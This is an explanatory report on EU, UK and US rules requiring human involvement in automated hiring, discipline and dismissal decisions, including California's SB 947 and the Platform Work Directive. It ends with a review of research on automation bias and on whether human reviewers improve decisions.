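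The retail chain could easily prove that its recruiter had the authority to reach a different result and that the applications were one click away. But anyone checking the log would see that she opened none of them, so her authority and access made no difference. The applicants had not been heard either, although this probably counts for less in hiring than it did in the Uber case, because Uber was accusing drivers of dishonesty and taking away work they already had, and no employer can speak to everyone it turns down.

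The same court also ruled on a request by six Uber drivers for their personal data and for information on how the company's systems matched them with passengers, set prices and used ratings. Drivers for Ola, an Indian ride-hailing company, brought a similar case. The court ordered both companies to disclose specified data and meaningful information about certain automated systems. In the Ola case, a lower court had already held that automatic deductions from drivers' earnings were solely automated decisions, so the rules on such decisions can apply even when a person loses less than their whole livelihood.

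These are judgments of one Dutch court, and courts elsewhere in the EU do not have to follow them. They are still among the most useful guides for employers, because the GDPR does not define human involvement and the judges looked at how a company's review worked in practice.

### The attempt to relax Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to rewrite Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of changes to the EU's digital laws. The new text would have replaced the right not to be subject to automated decisions with a statement that such decisions are allowed under certain conditions. It would have kept the three exceptions but made the one for contracts easier to use.

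The Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026) explains that the aim of this was legal certainty. The fact that a human could also take a decision should not prevent a company from leaving it to software. Where several automated methods worked equally well, the company would have to use the less intrusive one.

Under that version, an applicant could no longer defeat the retail chain's argument merely by pointing out that someone could have read the applications in 17 hours. The chain would still have to show that the decision was necessary for a contract, and to provide a human review on request, because the proposal did not change those safeguards.

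Aida Ponce Del Castillo and Thomas le Bonniec, researchers at the European Trade Union Institute, tested the proposal on four workplace cases that had led to enforcement or successful claims. According to Turki, they concluded that Uber would have been in a stronger position, because it could have argued that automated fraud detection was necessary for its contracts with drivers even though a human could have made the decisions. That is plausible for the contract exception, but the proposal would not have helped Uber show that its reviewers were meaningfully involved, which was the point on which it lost.

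The researchers were also concerned about evidence. The drivers had used their GDPR right of access to obtain information that became important to their claims. Under the Commission's proposal, a company could resist a request made for a purpose other than data protection, such as preparing for an employment dispute. The institute that published the study belongs to the trade union movement, and the study describes possible effects of a text that is not yet law. But the risk to claimants is clear, because the employer usually holds the only record of what its reviewer did.

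On 20 February 2026, Cyprus circulated a compromise draft as holder of the rotating presidency of the Council, where member states' governments negotiate. *Assessment of the first draft*, by the digital rights network EDRi, reports that the draft deleted the whole change to Article 22. The draft also narrowed the ground for refusing access requests by requiring a company to demonstrate an abusive intention. Its examples include someone who offers to withdraw a request in return for a benefit, which is quite unlike a driver trying to learn why an account was closed. EDRi wanted the new ground for refusal removed.

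A presidency draft is only a basis for discussion. Member states settled their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, as the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that this position keeps the GDPR's existing definition of personal data, which the Commission had also wanted to change. The European Parliament was still discussing the package in mid-November. Until Parliament and the Council agree on a common text, Article 22 applies as it has since 2018.

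### What the AI Act will require

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, classifies most AI systems for managing staff as "high-risk" and requires that a person be able to control them. This category covers AI that filters job applications, evaluates candidates, influences decisions on promotion and dismissal, monitors performance, or assigns tasks according to people's behaviour or personal traits.

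Some systems on the list are exempt from the label because they do only a narrow or preparatory task. The exemption does not cover systems that profile people, so a vendor could not easily claim it for a tool that scores applicants' personalities.

Article 14 is addressed to the provider, usually the company that developed the system. It must design the system so that the people overseeing it can, as far as appropriate:

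- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output;
- stop the system safely.

Article 26 applies to the organisation that uses the system, here the retail chain. The chain must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months where it controls them, and tell workers and their representatives before using the system at work. It must tell job applicants if such a system helps to make decisions about them.

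Neither article requires a person to approve each rejection. If the retail chain appointed a trained recruiter, gave her every control in the list and let her click "reject all red", it would not be obvious which duty it had broken. That might depend on the provider's instructions. If the provider told customers to examine each low-scoring candidate before rejecting them, the click would breach Article 26. If the instructions did not cover this, an authority would have to argue that oversight is not effective when the overseer never looks at an application. The AI Act is therefore not a substitute for Article 22, which continues to apply alongside it.

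The retail chain has no duties under these two articles yet. They were due to apply from 2 August 2026, and some pages published that year still give this date. The date for employment systems is now 2 December 2027, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready in time, according to Digital Watch's *Council compromise text advances EU AI Act changes*. The Council gave final approval to this amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, in June 2026, according to EUbusiness' *Final green light for simpler, streamlined EU rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). It is separate from the similarly named package on the GDPR, which is unfinished.

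Under the Act's transitional rules, these duties generally apply to a system already on the market before the start date only if its design later changes significantly. A private company that installs a screening tool in 2026 and does not change its design may therefore have few of these duties even in 2028.

The Act also excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, such as "issue a warning after three late arrivals", because it is not AI in the legal sense. This exclusion affects some of the most serious decisions about staff. Stan notes that most of the tools firms use to sanction workers are not AI. Article 22 can still cover these tools if nobody takes a meaningful part in the decision.

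### Platform workers

The EU's clearest requirement for a human decision is in the Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024. Under Article 10, a human must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a platform worker's account or contract, or any other decision that does equivalent harm. A platform cannot avoid this requirement through a contract or the worker's consent. The rule protects genuinely self-employed people as well as employees.

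Article 10 also requires platforms to evaluate, at least every two years, how decisions that software makes or supports affect working conditions and equal treatment, and to involve workers' representatives in the evaluation. Platforms must have enough staff to do this, and those staff must have the competence, training and authority to override the software. The platform may not dismiss or discipline them for using that authority. This protects reviewers who have the formal power to disagree but fear the consequences, a problem that Article 22 leaves open.

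Article 11 gives workers the right to have the platform review a decision after it is made. The platform must answer a request in writing within two weeks and give adequate reasons. If the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is impossible, pay compensation. The platform must also explain decisions.

Article 11 is easier to use than Article 22 because its right of review covers decisions that software "supports" as well as those it makes. A courier who asks for a review does not first have to prove that the human reviewer's role was only symbolic, as the Uber drivers had to argue.

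Suppose the retail chain's recruiter instead worked for a delivery app and clicked "close all flagged accounts". The company could say that a human had made the decisions. Article 10 does not specify how much thought a decision requires, but requiring a human decision would make little sense if approving an unread list were enough. A court would probably look for the same things as the judges in Amsterdam did. The directive does not cover the 340 job applicants, because a retail chain is not a labour platform.

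Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. On that day, the Commission urged them to do so "swiftly, fully and effectively" (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026). Only four had finished (Stawiska, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, 2026), namely Estonia, Italy, Lithuania and Slovakia (Haász, 2026). A day earlier, Simet and Bacciarelli had counted three, without Lithuania (*EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection*, 2026).

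Of the other 23 countries, about ten had completed consultations or published plans, according to Haász, while Bulgaria, Sweden and Czechia had already put parts of the directive into effect. Malta and Cyprus had laws on the employment status of platform workers. Stawiska reports that unions fear some governments will use implementation to weaken existing labour law.

The delay matters because a directive is an instruction to governments. A courier generally cannot enforce it directly against a private company in a country that has not implemented it, although national courts must interpret existing law in line with it as far as they can. About 43 million people in the EU work through platforms, and for most of them Article 22 remains the main protection against an automated suspension.

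### Ordinary employees and the Quality Jobs Act

An employee in a warehouse or a call centre can therefore have weaker rights against automated management than a courier in Estonia. Aloisi and De Stefano argue that the GDPR does not solve this problem, because an employer can comply with data protection rules and still impose unreasonable targets or unfair schedules. They want independent human review for all workers, a duty to suspend harmful systems, and liability for employers even when a vendor supplied the software.

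In a December 2025 resolution, the European Parliament recommended a directive with similar rules on algorithmic management for workplaces in general. Humans would have to make all decisions on starting or ending employment, renewing a contract and changing pay, and workers could ask for a review. Employers would be banned from monitoring workers' emotional states, private conversations or time off duty.

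Parliament can request a law, but only the Commission can propose one. Agence Europe, which described the Commission's intentions as vague, reports that it repeated its commitment to respond with a legislative act, subject to consulting employers and unions. This is likely to be the Quality Jobs Act, a planned law on working conditions. The European Commission's *Commission opens second-phase consultation on Quality Jobs Act* (2026) lists algorithmic management among five areas for action. It refers to making automated decisions "more transparent and human-centred" and protecting employees from excessive monitoring.

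The Commission had not published the proposal by early December 2026. Teraz.sk's *Odborári žiadajú EK prepracovať zákon o kvalitných pracovných miestach* (2026), a Slovak news report of 7 December, gives 15 December as the expected date and says that trade unions were already asking for changes. In July, Pape (2026) cautioned in *Towards a quality jobs act* that the Commission might not propose new measures in all five areas. The proposal will need the agreement of Parliament and the member states, and if it is a directive, governments will then have time to implement it. The repeated delays in 2026 suggest that employees will not gain new rights from it soon.

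Parliament's version would apply to the retail chain, since rejecting an applicant is a decision on whether to start employment. The employer could no longer argue that an automated decision was necessary. Unless the final text defined what taking a decision involves, it would be unclear whether a person who clicks "reject all red" has taken the 340 decisions.

### How Britain changed the rule

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR, including Article 22, as domestic law when it left the EU. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 with Articles 22A to 22D, which took effect in February 2026. The test for which decisions are covered is nearly the same. A decision must have a legal or similarly significant effect and be taken without meaningful human involvement. Anyone applying the test must also consider how far the decision relied on profiling.

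What follows from the trigger has changed. An employer no longer needs one of the three exceptions in order to make an ordinary hiring decision automatically. It needs a lawful reason for using the data, as it does for any processing, and it must provide four safeguards:

- information about the decision;
- a chance for the person to put their case;
- human intervention on request;
- a way to contest the decision.

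Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data, such as data about health, ethnic origin or trade union membership. To leave a significant decision based on such data to software, an employer generally needs either explicit consent, or a legal or contractual basis together with a substantial public interest. These conditions could apply to a tool that analyses video interviews if it infers whether a candidate has a disability. Ministers can also make regulations defining what counts as meaningful human involvement, so they could widen or narrow the rule without a new Act.

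A retail chain in Leeds could therefore lawfully have the software reject the 340 applicants without the click, provided that the company used no sensitive data and offered the safeguards. The click may even put the company at greater legal risk than openly automating the decision. Managers who believe the click makes the decision human will probably not tell applicants that it was automated or offer them a review, and the company will then break the law.

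Many of the employers in the ICO's recruitment inquiry seem to have made this mistake. An employer that misunderstood its own process might have broken a prohibition under the old law, but under the new law it denies applicants the safeguards, their main remaining protection in data protection law. Equality law still applies, but it helps only if the decision was discriminatory.

Under the ICO's draft guidance, rejecting red-rated candidates after only a glance counts as a solely automated decision, so a decision involving only the recruiter's click would too. The guidance does not bind courts, and the final version could differ, but a British employer that relied on the click would be going against its regulator's stated view.

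The reform favours employers with many applicants. One argument for it is that a person who must approve thousands of rejections may do no more than click, but would have time to read the few that applicants dispute. But the safeguards help only those who ask. If 5 of the 340 applicants request a review and the tool has wrongly rejected 30, at least 25 mistakes will stand. Under EU law, properly applied, the recruiter should have looked at all 340 before anyone received an email, unless an exception applied.

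### Checks on recruiters in 2027

On 11 November 2026 the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data protection authorities, chose automated decisions in recruitment as the subject of its next joint enforcement action. Participating authorities will examine tools that screen candidates, including those that use AI. They will concentrate on how employers apply Article 22 and on applicants' right to obtain information about such decisions.

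National authorities decide whether to take part, so the action may cover only some countries. It will begin during 2027, probably before the AI Act's duties for employment systems apply. The British regulator is not a member of the board, but authorities can learn from its inquiry, which relied on what employers volunteered about their own hiring. Authorities that want to find one-click rejections will also need the software's logs.

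## What must American employers do?

No general federal statute requires a person to take part in a decision to hire, discipline or dismiss someone. An American employer can leave such decisions to software unless state or local law, or a contract, forbids it. From July 2027, California will forbid it for discipline and dismissal.

Federal discrimination law, the main basis of the case against Workday, applies whether a manager or a program makes the decision. But it regulates the reasons for a decision and its effects, so it allows a fair decision that no human saw. The Fair Credit Reporting Act comes a little closer to requiring review. Before an employer rejects or dismisses someone because of a background-check company's report, it must give that person a copy, so that they can point out mistakes. Most American employees work "at will", meaning their employer can dismiss them without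 giving a reason, which limits what a right to human review can achieve.

### Can the states still make their own rules?

The federal government has tried to discourage states from filling this gap. The Mendocino Voice's *Union leaders have a message for Newsom* (2026) mentions that President Trump and some Republicans in Congress have moved against state regulation of AI. In a December 2025 executive order, Trump told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened some states with the loss of federal broadband money.

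An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Congress could override state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed ban on enforcing them, and no such ban had become law by early December 2026. States can still pass AI laws, though federal pressure has made doing so riskier.

### What SB 947 requires

California used that power on 30 September 2026, when Governor Gavin Newsom signed Senate Bill 947, the No Robo Bosses Act. It forbids employers to rely solely on software to discipline or dismiss workers. No other state has such a ban, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026). The Act takes effect on 1 July 2027 and applies to public and private employers of any size.

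GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026) reproduces the final text of the Act. The Act covers software that uses machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI to produce a "simplified output", such as a score or recommendation, that helps or replaces human judgement and materially affects people. It excludes calculators and databases. "Data analytics" is a broad term, so the Act probably covers some simple rule-based tools that the EU's AI Act leaves out.

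An employer may not rely *solely* on software to discipline or dismiss an employee. If it relies *primarily* on the software's output, it must direct a human to "corroborate" the decision, which means finding information that supports it. The Act suggests supervisors' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews and witness interviews, but the reviewer need not use any of these. The reviewer may also use the data behind the output.

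CDF Labor Law's *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026) tells employers that the reviewer will need to go through the evaluations, files and interviews. This is good practice, but the Act does not require it.

If the employer cannot corroborate the output, or the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision. The employer can still dismiss the employee on other grounds or, if the employment is at will, without giving a reason.

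An employer that relied primarily on software to make a decision must give the employee a separate notice in plain language when it announces the decision. The notice must state that the employer relied primarily on an automated system and that a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output. It must also name a human contact and mention the ban on retaliation. The employee can then ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of their own data that the system used. The employee has no right of appeal, and the contact person has no duty to reconsider the decision.

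Even if people review the results, an employer may not use software to break employment, safety or civil rights laws, to infer protected characteristics such as religion or disability, or to predict that workers will exercise their legal rights and punish them for it.

The penalty is $500 per violation. Only the Labor Commissioner, who enforces California's employment standards, and public prosecutors can enforce the Act directly. In a civil action, they can also seek injunctions, punitive damages and legal fees. The law professor Robin Feldman told the Guardian, "Workers can't sue" (quoted in SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act*, 2026). Workers may still be able to sue indirectly, because California's Private Attorneys General Act lets employees sue for many Labor Code penalties on the state's behalf. SB 947 neither mentions nor excludes such suits, so the courts may have to decide whether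 they are allowed.

Employers and unions can opt out through a collective agreement, but only if the agreement explicitly waives the Act, sets pay and working conditions, and provides "protection from algorithmic management". The Act does not define that protection, so a union with little bargaining power could accept a weak version. The Act also has a narrow exemption for systems that employers need to meet federal requirements on developing aircraft or on defence, space and national security products.

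### What the legislature cut

SB 947 is the second attempt at such a law. Newsom vetoed the first, SB 7, in October 2025. In his veto message, quoted in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026), he objected to "unfocused notification requirements" for businesses using even harmless tools. He also opposed limits on using customer ratings.

The new bill therefore left out SB 7's advance notice to workers, its notice to job applicants and its limits on customer ratings. Early versions gave workers the right to sue, but legislators had removed it by mid-June 2026. The largest cuts came with the last amendment, which LegiScan's *CA SB947* (2026) dates to 21 August, ten days before the bill passed. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows the words that legislators removed and added.

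| Subject | Before the August amendment | Final Act |
|---|---|---|
| Workers covered | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| Decisions covered | Discipline, dismissal and deactivation | Discipline and dismissal |
| The reviewer's task | Conduct an "independent investigation" and compile supporting information | Corroborate the decision, if necessary from the system's own data |
| Predictions | No predicting of behaviour, beliefs or intentions for use in employment decisions | No predicting and punishing of workers' use of their legal rights |
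| What the worker can obtain | A copy of 12 months of data, the output, the supporting information, the vendor's name and any impact assessment | A description of the worker's own data |
| Labor Commissioner | Must enforce | May enforce |
| Burden of proof | No special rule | On the employer, once someone shows that it used such a system |

SB 947 no longer covers contractors or deactivation, which matters most to app-based drivers and couriers because California law generally allows platforms to treat them as contractors. Uber and Lyft were among the bill's registered opponents. If a platform closes a Los Angeles driver's account after a failed face check, the driver will have no rights under SB 947, whereas a driver in Estonia can already insist that a human make the decision.

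The Assembly committee's examples show how much the Act has narrowed. A company put AI-powered cameras in its delivery vans, and drivers lost a bonus because the software penalised them when other cars cut them off. Under the final Act, the drivers would have to argue that losing a bonus is discipline. The committee also describes a product that predicts which groups of workers might quit or join a union. An employer may still predict who will quit, but it may not punish workers because it predicts they will join a union.

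The August amendment changes the reviewer's task in a way that could affect every case. It allows a reviewer to reread the same data that led to the software's error, whereas the investigators in the earlier fraud example used different evidence.

### A warehouse worker flagged for idle time

A warehouse near Fresno gives each worker a handheld scanner. The employer's software adds up the minutes when the scanner records nothing, flags any shift with more than 30 idle minutes, and recommends dismissal after a third flag. Amazon has used a similar measure, called "time off task". SmarterArticles reports that in 2021 the company began averaging it over a longer period to reduce "noise".

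One worker already has two flags. On Tuesday her scanner is idle for 47 minutes because a conveyor jams for 35 minutes and she spends 12 in the toilet. Without the jam she would be well below the limit, but the software has no data about the conveyor.

Suppose first that the software sends her a dismissal letter without anyone looking at the case. The employer has relied solely on an automated system and broken the Act, even if she had been idle, because the ban applies whether or not the software was right. The employer might reply that a supervisor could have stopped the letter, as Amazon said of its Baltimore warehouse. The Act does not define "solely", but a supervisor's unused power to stop the letter would be weak evidence that the employer relied on anything besides the software.

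Now suppose that the software only recommends dismissal and a personnel officer has to approve it. If the third flag is the main reason for dismissing her, the employer relies primarily on the system and the officer must corroborate the decision. The result could depend on where the officer looks:

- In the scanner log, the officer finds 47 minutes without a scan. The log supports the recommendation, the officer approves it, and the worker loses her job with a notice that a human reviewed the decision.
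- In the maintenance record, or by asking the worker, the officer learns about the conveyor. The 47 minutes are accurate but misleading, so the employer may not use the output to dismiss her.

Both reviews appear to meet the Act's wording. Because the Act refers to corroborating "the decision", a court could decide that an officer who only confirms the number has corroborated just the output. But the Act also expressly allows use of the system's own data, so an employer would have a reasonable defence.

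In a third version, the worker's supervisor has been concerned about her for weeks. He has written down several long absences he saw himself, has spoken to her twice, and would have dismissed her even without the third flag. The software played a part, but the employer did not primarily rely on it and so does not have to corroborate the output, send the notice or describe the data. The worker may never learn that there was a flag.

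An older Californian law on warehouse quotas might help her more. It lets workers at large warehouses request 90 days of their own work-speed data, and it forbids quotas that prevent them from using the toilet. It would help her only if an idle-time limit counts as a quota, which is uncertain. SB 947 expressly leaves the notice rules on quotas in place.

### Does "primarily" leave an easy way out?

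The Act does not define "primarily". An employer could try to avoid the review and the notice by asking a supervisor to add two sentences about the worker's attitude, then saying that the supervisor's opinion was the main reason. European law is similarly unclear about how heavily a lender must "draw" on a credit score before the score counts as the decision.

The burden of proof is the best answer to this objection. Once someone shows that an employer used an automated system to make a disciplinary decision, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it met its duties. A supervisor's dated notes from the month before the flag appeared would be convincing proof, but two sentences written afterward would not.

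The answer has two weaknesses. Somebody must first show that the employer used a system, but workers receive no notice if their employer denies relying primarily on one. The clause is also badly drafted. Its opening refers to a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", although the amendment that added the clause removed deactivation from the rest of the Act. Because the opening does not mention termination, an employer could argue that the burden does not shift in dismissal cases. That argument is unlikely to succeed, because the same sentence mentions termination at the end.

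Employers also have only a weak financial incentive to comply. If a review and a notice cost $100 in staff time and the penalty for skipping them is $500, skipping them is cheaper unless the employer expects to be caught more than one time in five. Punitive damages, legal fees and several violations in one case could make compliance cheaper, but only if the authorities choose to act.

The objection is therefore largely right for now, although the Labor Commissioner could weaken it by asking large warehouses for their dismissal records without waiting for complaints. For many employers, the notice will be the main reason to deny that they relied primarily on software. They can corroborate a software flag from the flag's own data in minutes, but telling a dismissed worker in writing that software was the main basis for the decision invites a dispute.

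### Are the duties too heavy?

Business groups made the opposite complaint. According to Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026), the California Chamber of Commerce opposed the bill because of compliance costs and potential penalties. Its coalition told the Assembly committee in June that the bill regulated even low-risk tools, exposed the smallest employers to costly litigation, and could discourage software that reduces bias. SmarterArticles reports that Danielle Ochs, a lawyer who represents employers, complained to the Guardian of "10 hoops" for each tool.

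Much of the coalition's criticism applies less to the final Act than to the earlier version it addressed. The corroboration rule does not apply when employers use software to schedule, rank or hire. Employers do not have to announce their tools in advance, and workers have no direct right to sue. Reading a file, which a careful employer would do anyway, and sending a one-page notice are a small burden when a dismissal may cost someone their income.

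The complaint is stronger for minor discipline. The Act does not define a "disciplinary decision", but a written warning probably is one. If software at a warehouse with 1,000 employees generates 200 warnings a month, and each takes 15 minutes to check and send with its notice, the work takes 50 hours, or almost a third of one person's month. A legislature could reasonably have set lighter duties for a first warning. But repeated warnings often lead to dismissal, and in the Fresno example an officer who checked only the third flag would not know whether the first two were sound. An employer that finds 200 checks a month too expensive could issue fewer automatic warnings.

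Small employers have a fair complaint, since the Act makes no exception for them and they are the least likely to have a personnel department. But a bakery owner who decides whom to dismiss, using a scheduling app as one source of information, does not have to arrange a review.

Supporters argued that the problem was already widespread. They cited a 2025 survey by ResumeBuilder, a company that sells help with CVs. In it, 60% of managers said they used AI for critical decisions about workers, and a fifth of those, or 12% of all managers surveyed, let it make final decisions without human input. A commercial online survey is weak evidence for such a precise figure, and the decisions included pay rises, which the final Act does not cover.

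### Other state rules

California's civil rights rules on automated decisions had applied for a year when Annette Bernhardt of the UC Berkeley Labor Center said that employers' use of these systems had "literally no rules of the road" (Merchant, 2026, *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US*). Her claim is therefore too strong even for California. Several other states have also passed laws, but these rely more on notice and discrimination claims than on requiring a human decision-maker.

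| Rule | Decisions covered | Is a human required? | Notice | Appeal | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 947 | Discipline and dismissal of employees | Yes | With the decision, if the employer relied primarily on software | No | 1 July 2027 |
| California, civil rights rules | Employment decisions that software makes or helps to make, including hiring | No | No special notice | No, but workers can complain of discrimination | 1 October 2025 |
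| California, privacy rules | Hiring, work assignment, pay, promotion, suspension and dismissal, where software replaces human judgement | No, but real human involvement takes a decision outside the rules | Before use | Opt-out or human appeal, with exceptions for some hiring, assignment and pay decisions | 1 January 2027 |
| Colorado, 2026 law | Important employment decisions that software materially influences | Only on request, after an adverse decision and where commercially reasonable | At the point of use and after an adverse decision | Yes, by human review | 1 January 2027 |
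| Illinois, Human Rights Act | Decisions using AI in recruitment, hiring, promotion, discipline, dismissal and terms of employment | No | That the employer uses AI for these purposes | No, but workers can complain of discrimination | 1 January 2026 |
| Connecticut, 2026 law | Employment decisions that software makes or materially influences | No | Before the decision | No | 1 October 2027 for notices |

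California's privacy rules may matter as much as SB 947 to employees of larger private companies. They define human involvement more strictly. The person must know how to interpret the output, analyse it with any other relevant information, and have the authority to change the decision. An officer in Fresno who opened only the scanner log might satisfy SB 947 but fail this test. The employer would then have to notify workers before using the software and offer them either a way to opt out or an appeal to a human. SB 947 leaves these duties in force, so some workers will receive the advance notice that Newsom rejected in SB 7.

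Colorado, by contrast, has loosened its requirements. Its 2024 AI Act would have required impact assessments and reasonable care to prevent discrimination, but the legislature replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. The new law keeps notices, a chance to correct wrong data, and human review on request. The Fresno worker would have a better chance of telling someone about the conveyor under this law than under SB 947, but only after losing her job. Her employer could also argue that a review was not commercially reasonable.

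In Illinois, she would know that her employer used AI, if the idle-time software counts as AI. Under the state's AI provisions, though, she could challenge the dismissal only as discrimination, so a faulty flag that affected all workers equally would not be enough. She would learn more about the system from Connecticut's notice, but it would not give her a person to appeal to.

SB 947 does not protect job applicants. If the recruiter who clicked "reject all red" worked in California, the civil rights rules would cover her 340 rejections. From January 2027, the privacy rules probably would too, because she read none of the applications. The company would have to tell applicants about the tool before using it. It could refuse to let them opt out if it used the tool only to assess their ability to do the job and the tool worked as intended without unlawful discrimination. New York City requires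 bias audits for some hiring tools, but these audits examine results for groups of applicants and do not require a person to read each application.

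## Does a human reviewer make the decisions better?

A reviewer improves decisions only by correcting more mistakes than they introduce. Experiments suggest that reviewers often fail to do this, although lawmakers in the EU, the UK and California seem to assume that they succeed. Reviewers approve wrong outputs that look plausible and overturn correct ones. Whether review helps depends mainly on how often the software is wrong and whether the reviewer has information that the software lacks.

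### The arithmetic of review

Suppose that software gives a wrong result in a share *e* of cases. A reviewer catches and corrects a share *c* of those errors, but also wrongly reverses a share *s* of the correct results. Review then changes accuracy by

*e*·*c* − (1 − *e*)·*s*

If software screens 1,000 job applications and is wrong about 10% of them, it makes 100 errors. A recruiter who catches 20% of those errors corrects 20 decisions. If she also reverses 5% of the 900 correct decisions, she adds 45 errors. That leaves 875 correct decisions, so accuracy falls from 90% to 87.5%.

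Even a 5% slip rate matters, because it applies to the correct results, which outnumber the errors nine to one. At this error rate, review reduces the total number of errors only if reviewers catch errors at more than nine times the rate at which they spoil correct results. In general, *c*/*s* has to exceed (1 − *e*)/*e*, so reviewers need to be more careful as the software gets better.

| Share of outputs that are wrong | How many times higher *c* must be than *s* | Highest tolerable *s* if reviewers catch 20% of errors | Highest tolerable *s* if they catch 50% |
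|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 2.3 | 8.6% | 21.4% |
| 10% | 9 | 2.2% | 5.6% |
| 5% | 19 | 1.1% | 2.6% |
| 1% | 99 | 0.2% | 0.5% |

The recruiter in the example changed 65 of 1,000 outputs, an override rate of 6.5%. Of those changes, 45 were mistakes, but an inspector who saw only the override rate might take it as a sign of conscientious review.

Human review looks much more useful when reviewers see only the cases the software is likely to get wrong. In the earlier fraud example, where 84% of the flags were wrong, the independent investigators would raise accuracy among the flagged cases from 16% to 95%. Investigating flagged accounts before closing them is therefore a better use of people's time than rechecking everything a fairly accurate hiring tool produces.

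The formula treats all mistakes as equally bad, though some are worse than others. It also requires numbers that employers rarely have, especially about the applicants they reject. Researchers can work around the missing numbers by planting errors. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) cites a study by Biro and colleagues in which physicians reviewed patient messages drafted by AI and caught about a quarter to a third of the planted errors. If one message in ten were wrong and reviewers caught 30% of the errors, they would have to introduce errors into fewer than 3.3% of the correct messages to reduce the total number of errors.

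### Why people miss the machine's mistakes

Much of the research on this question comes from aviation and other work in which people supervise automatic equipment. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, brought together research on complacency and automation bias, and later writers on human review still rely on their account. Complacency means checking a machine too little because it seems reliable. Automation bias concerns the decision itself and produces two kinds of error. One is acting on wrong advice, as when a personnel officer dismisses a worker on a faulty flag even though the worker has explained the idle time. The other is failing to act because the machine gave no advice, as when a nurse overlooks a deteriorating patient because no alert appeared.

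According to Parasuraman and Manzey, experts and beginners are both susceptible to complacency and automation bias. Simple practice does not overcome complacency, and neither training nor instructions reliably prevent automation bias. An employer that tells its recruiters to "use their own judgement" has therefore done little to prevent either problem.

Workload is one cause of complacency, which appears when people have other tasks competing with the automated one for their attention. Ben Green, who studies algorithmic fairness at the University of Michigan, similarly said that reviewers of automated decisions often have many cases and a tight schedule (Hindi 2025, *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?*).

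Reviewers also miss mistakes because they understandably come to trust the software. A recruiter who checks 100 applications a day after software that is 99% accurate has screened them will find about one mistake a day, even if she misses none. She spends several minutes confirming the software's decisions on the other 99. After a few weeks she will probably conclude, correctly, that the software is nearly always right. She then reads faster and has less chance of noticing the rare mistake, because it looks much like everything else.

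Disagreeing is also harder than agreeing. Approval usually takes a click, while an override may require a written reason and a conversation with a manager. In interviews after the Joint Research Centre's experiment, described below, professionals saw themselves as representing their employer and expressed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. A reviewer who wrongly overrides a recommendation cannot blame the software for the mistake, as they could after approving a bad one.

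### People who copied a biased adviser

Wilson, Sim and colleagues (2025), in *No Thoughts Just AI*, tested how people respond to hiring advice that favours one race. They analysed 1,526 hiring tasks that 528 people in the United States completed online, covering 16 jobs from nurse practitioner to housekeeper. For each task, participants had four minutes to read five CVs and choose three people to interview. Four of the candidates were similarly well-qualified men, two white and two Black, Asian or Hispanic. The fifth had a CV written for a different job, so anyone who avoided him had to choose two men from one group and one from the other.

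Participants did the first task without advice. In the other three, they saw recommendations that were presented as an AI system's but that the researchers had set in advance. One set was neutral. Another was moderately biased, at a level the researchers derived from tests of real language models. The third recommended every candidate from one group and none from the other. The results for the better-paid jobs were as follows.

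| Advice | Share of recommendations favouring white candidates | Probability that participants favoured white candidates |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 49% |
| Neutral | 50% | 49% |
| Moderately biased towards white candidates | 74% | 75% |
| Only white candidates recommended | 100% | 90% |
| Moderately biased towards non-white candidates | 26% | 25% |
| Only non-white candidates recommended | 0% | 9% |

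Participants reproduced the moderate bias almost exactly. Their choices differed from the advice by a statistically significant amount only when it was completely one-sided, and even then about nine in ten followed it. Even participants who told the researchers that the recommendations were poor were much less likely to favour white candidates when the software recommended only non-white candidates.

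This is strong evidence that people pass on a bias, but weaker evidence that they miss errors. The four serious candidates were about equally good, so a participant who used the advice as a tie-breaker was not making an error. The discrimination appears only across many choices, and each participant made only four. Their choices also didn't affect a real company or real applicants, and they earned $8.65 for about 25 minutes' work. But a minute per CV is realistic, and real applicants near a pass mark are often hard to tell apart.

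### Professionals who ignored good advice

The Joint Research Centre recruited 1,411 personnel and banking professionals in Italy and Germany for a similar experiment, reported in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024).

The researchers had 528 members of the public add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. They then trained AI systems to predict who would do well. A "generic" version, whose inputs included gender and nationality, strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. A "fair" version used neither characteristic.

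Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times, either alone or with advice from one of these versions. Their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed. The researchers warned everyone who received the generic advice that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

The professionals took surprisingly little notice of the software. When it graded one applicant two points above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. They followed the fair and the discriminatory advice equally often. Most of them would have earned significantly more by always following either version's advice, but they earned no more than colleagues who had no AI.

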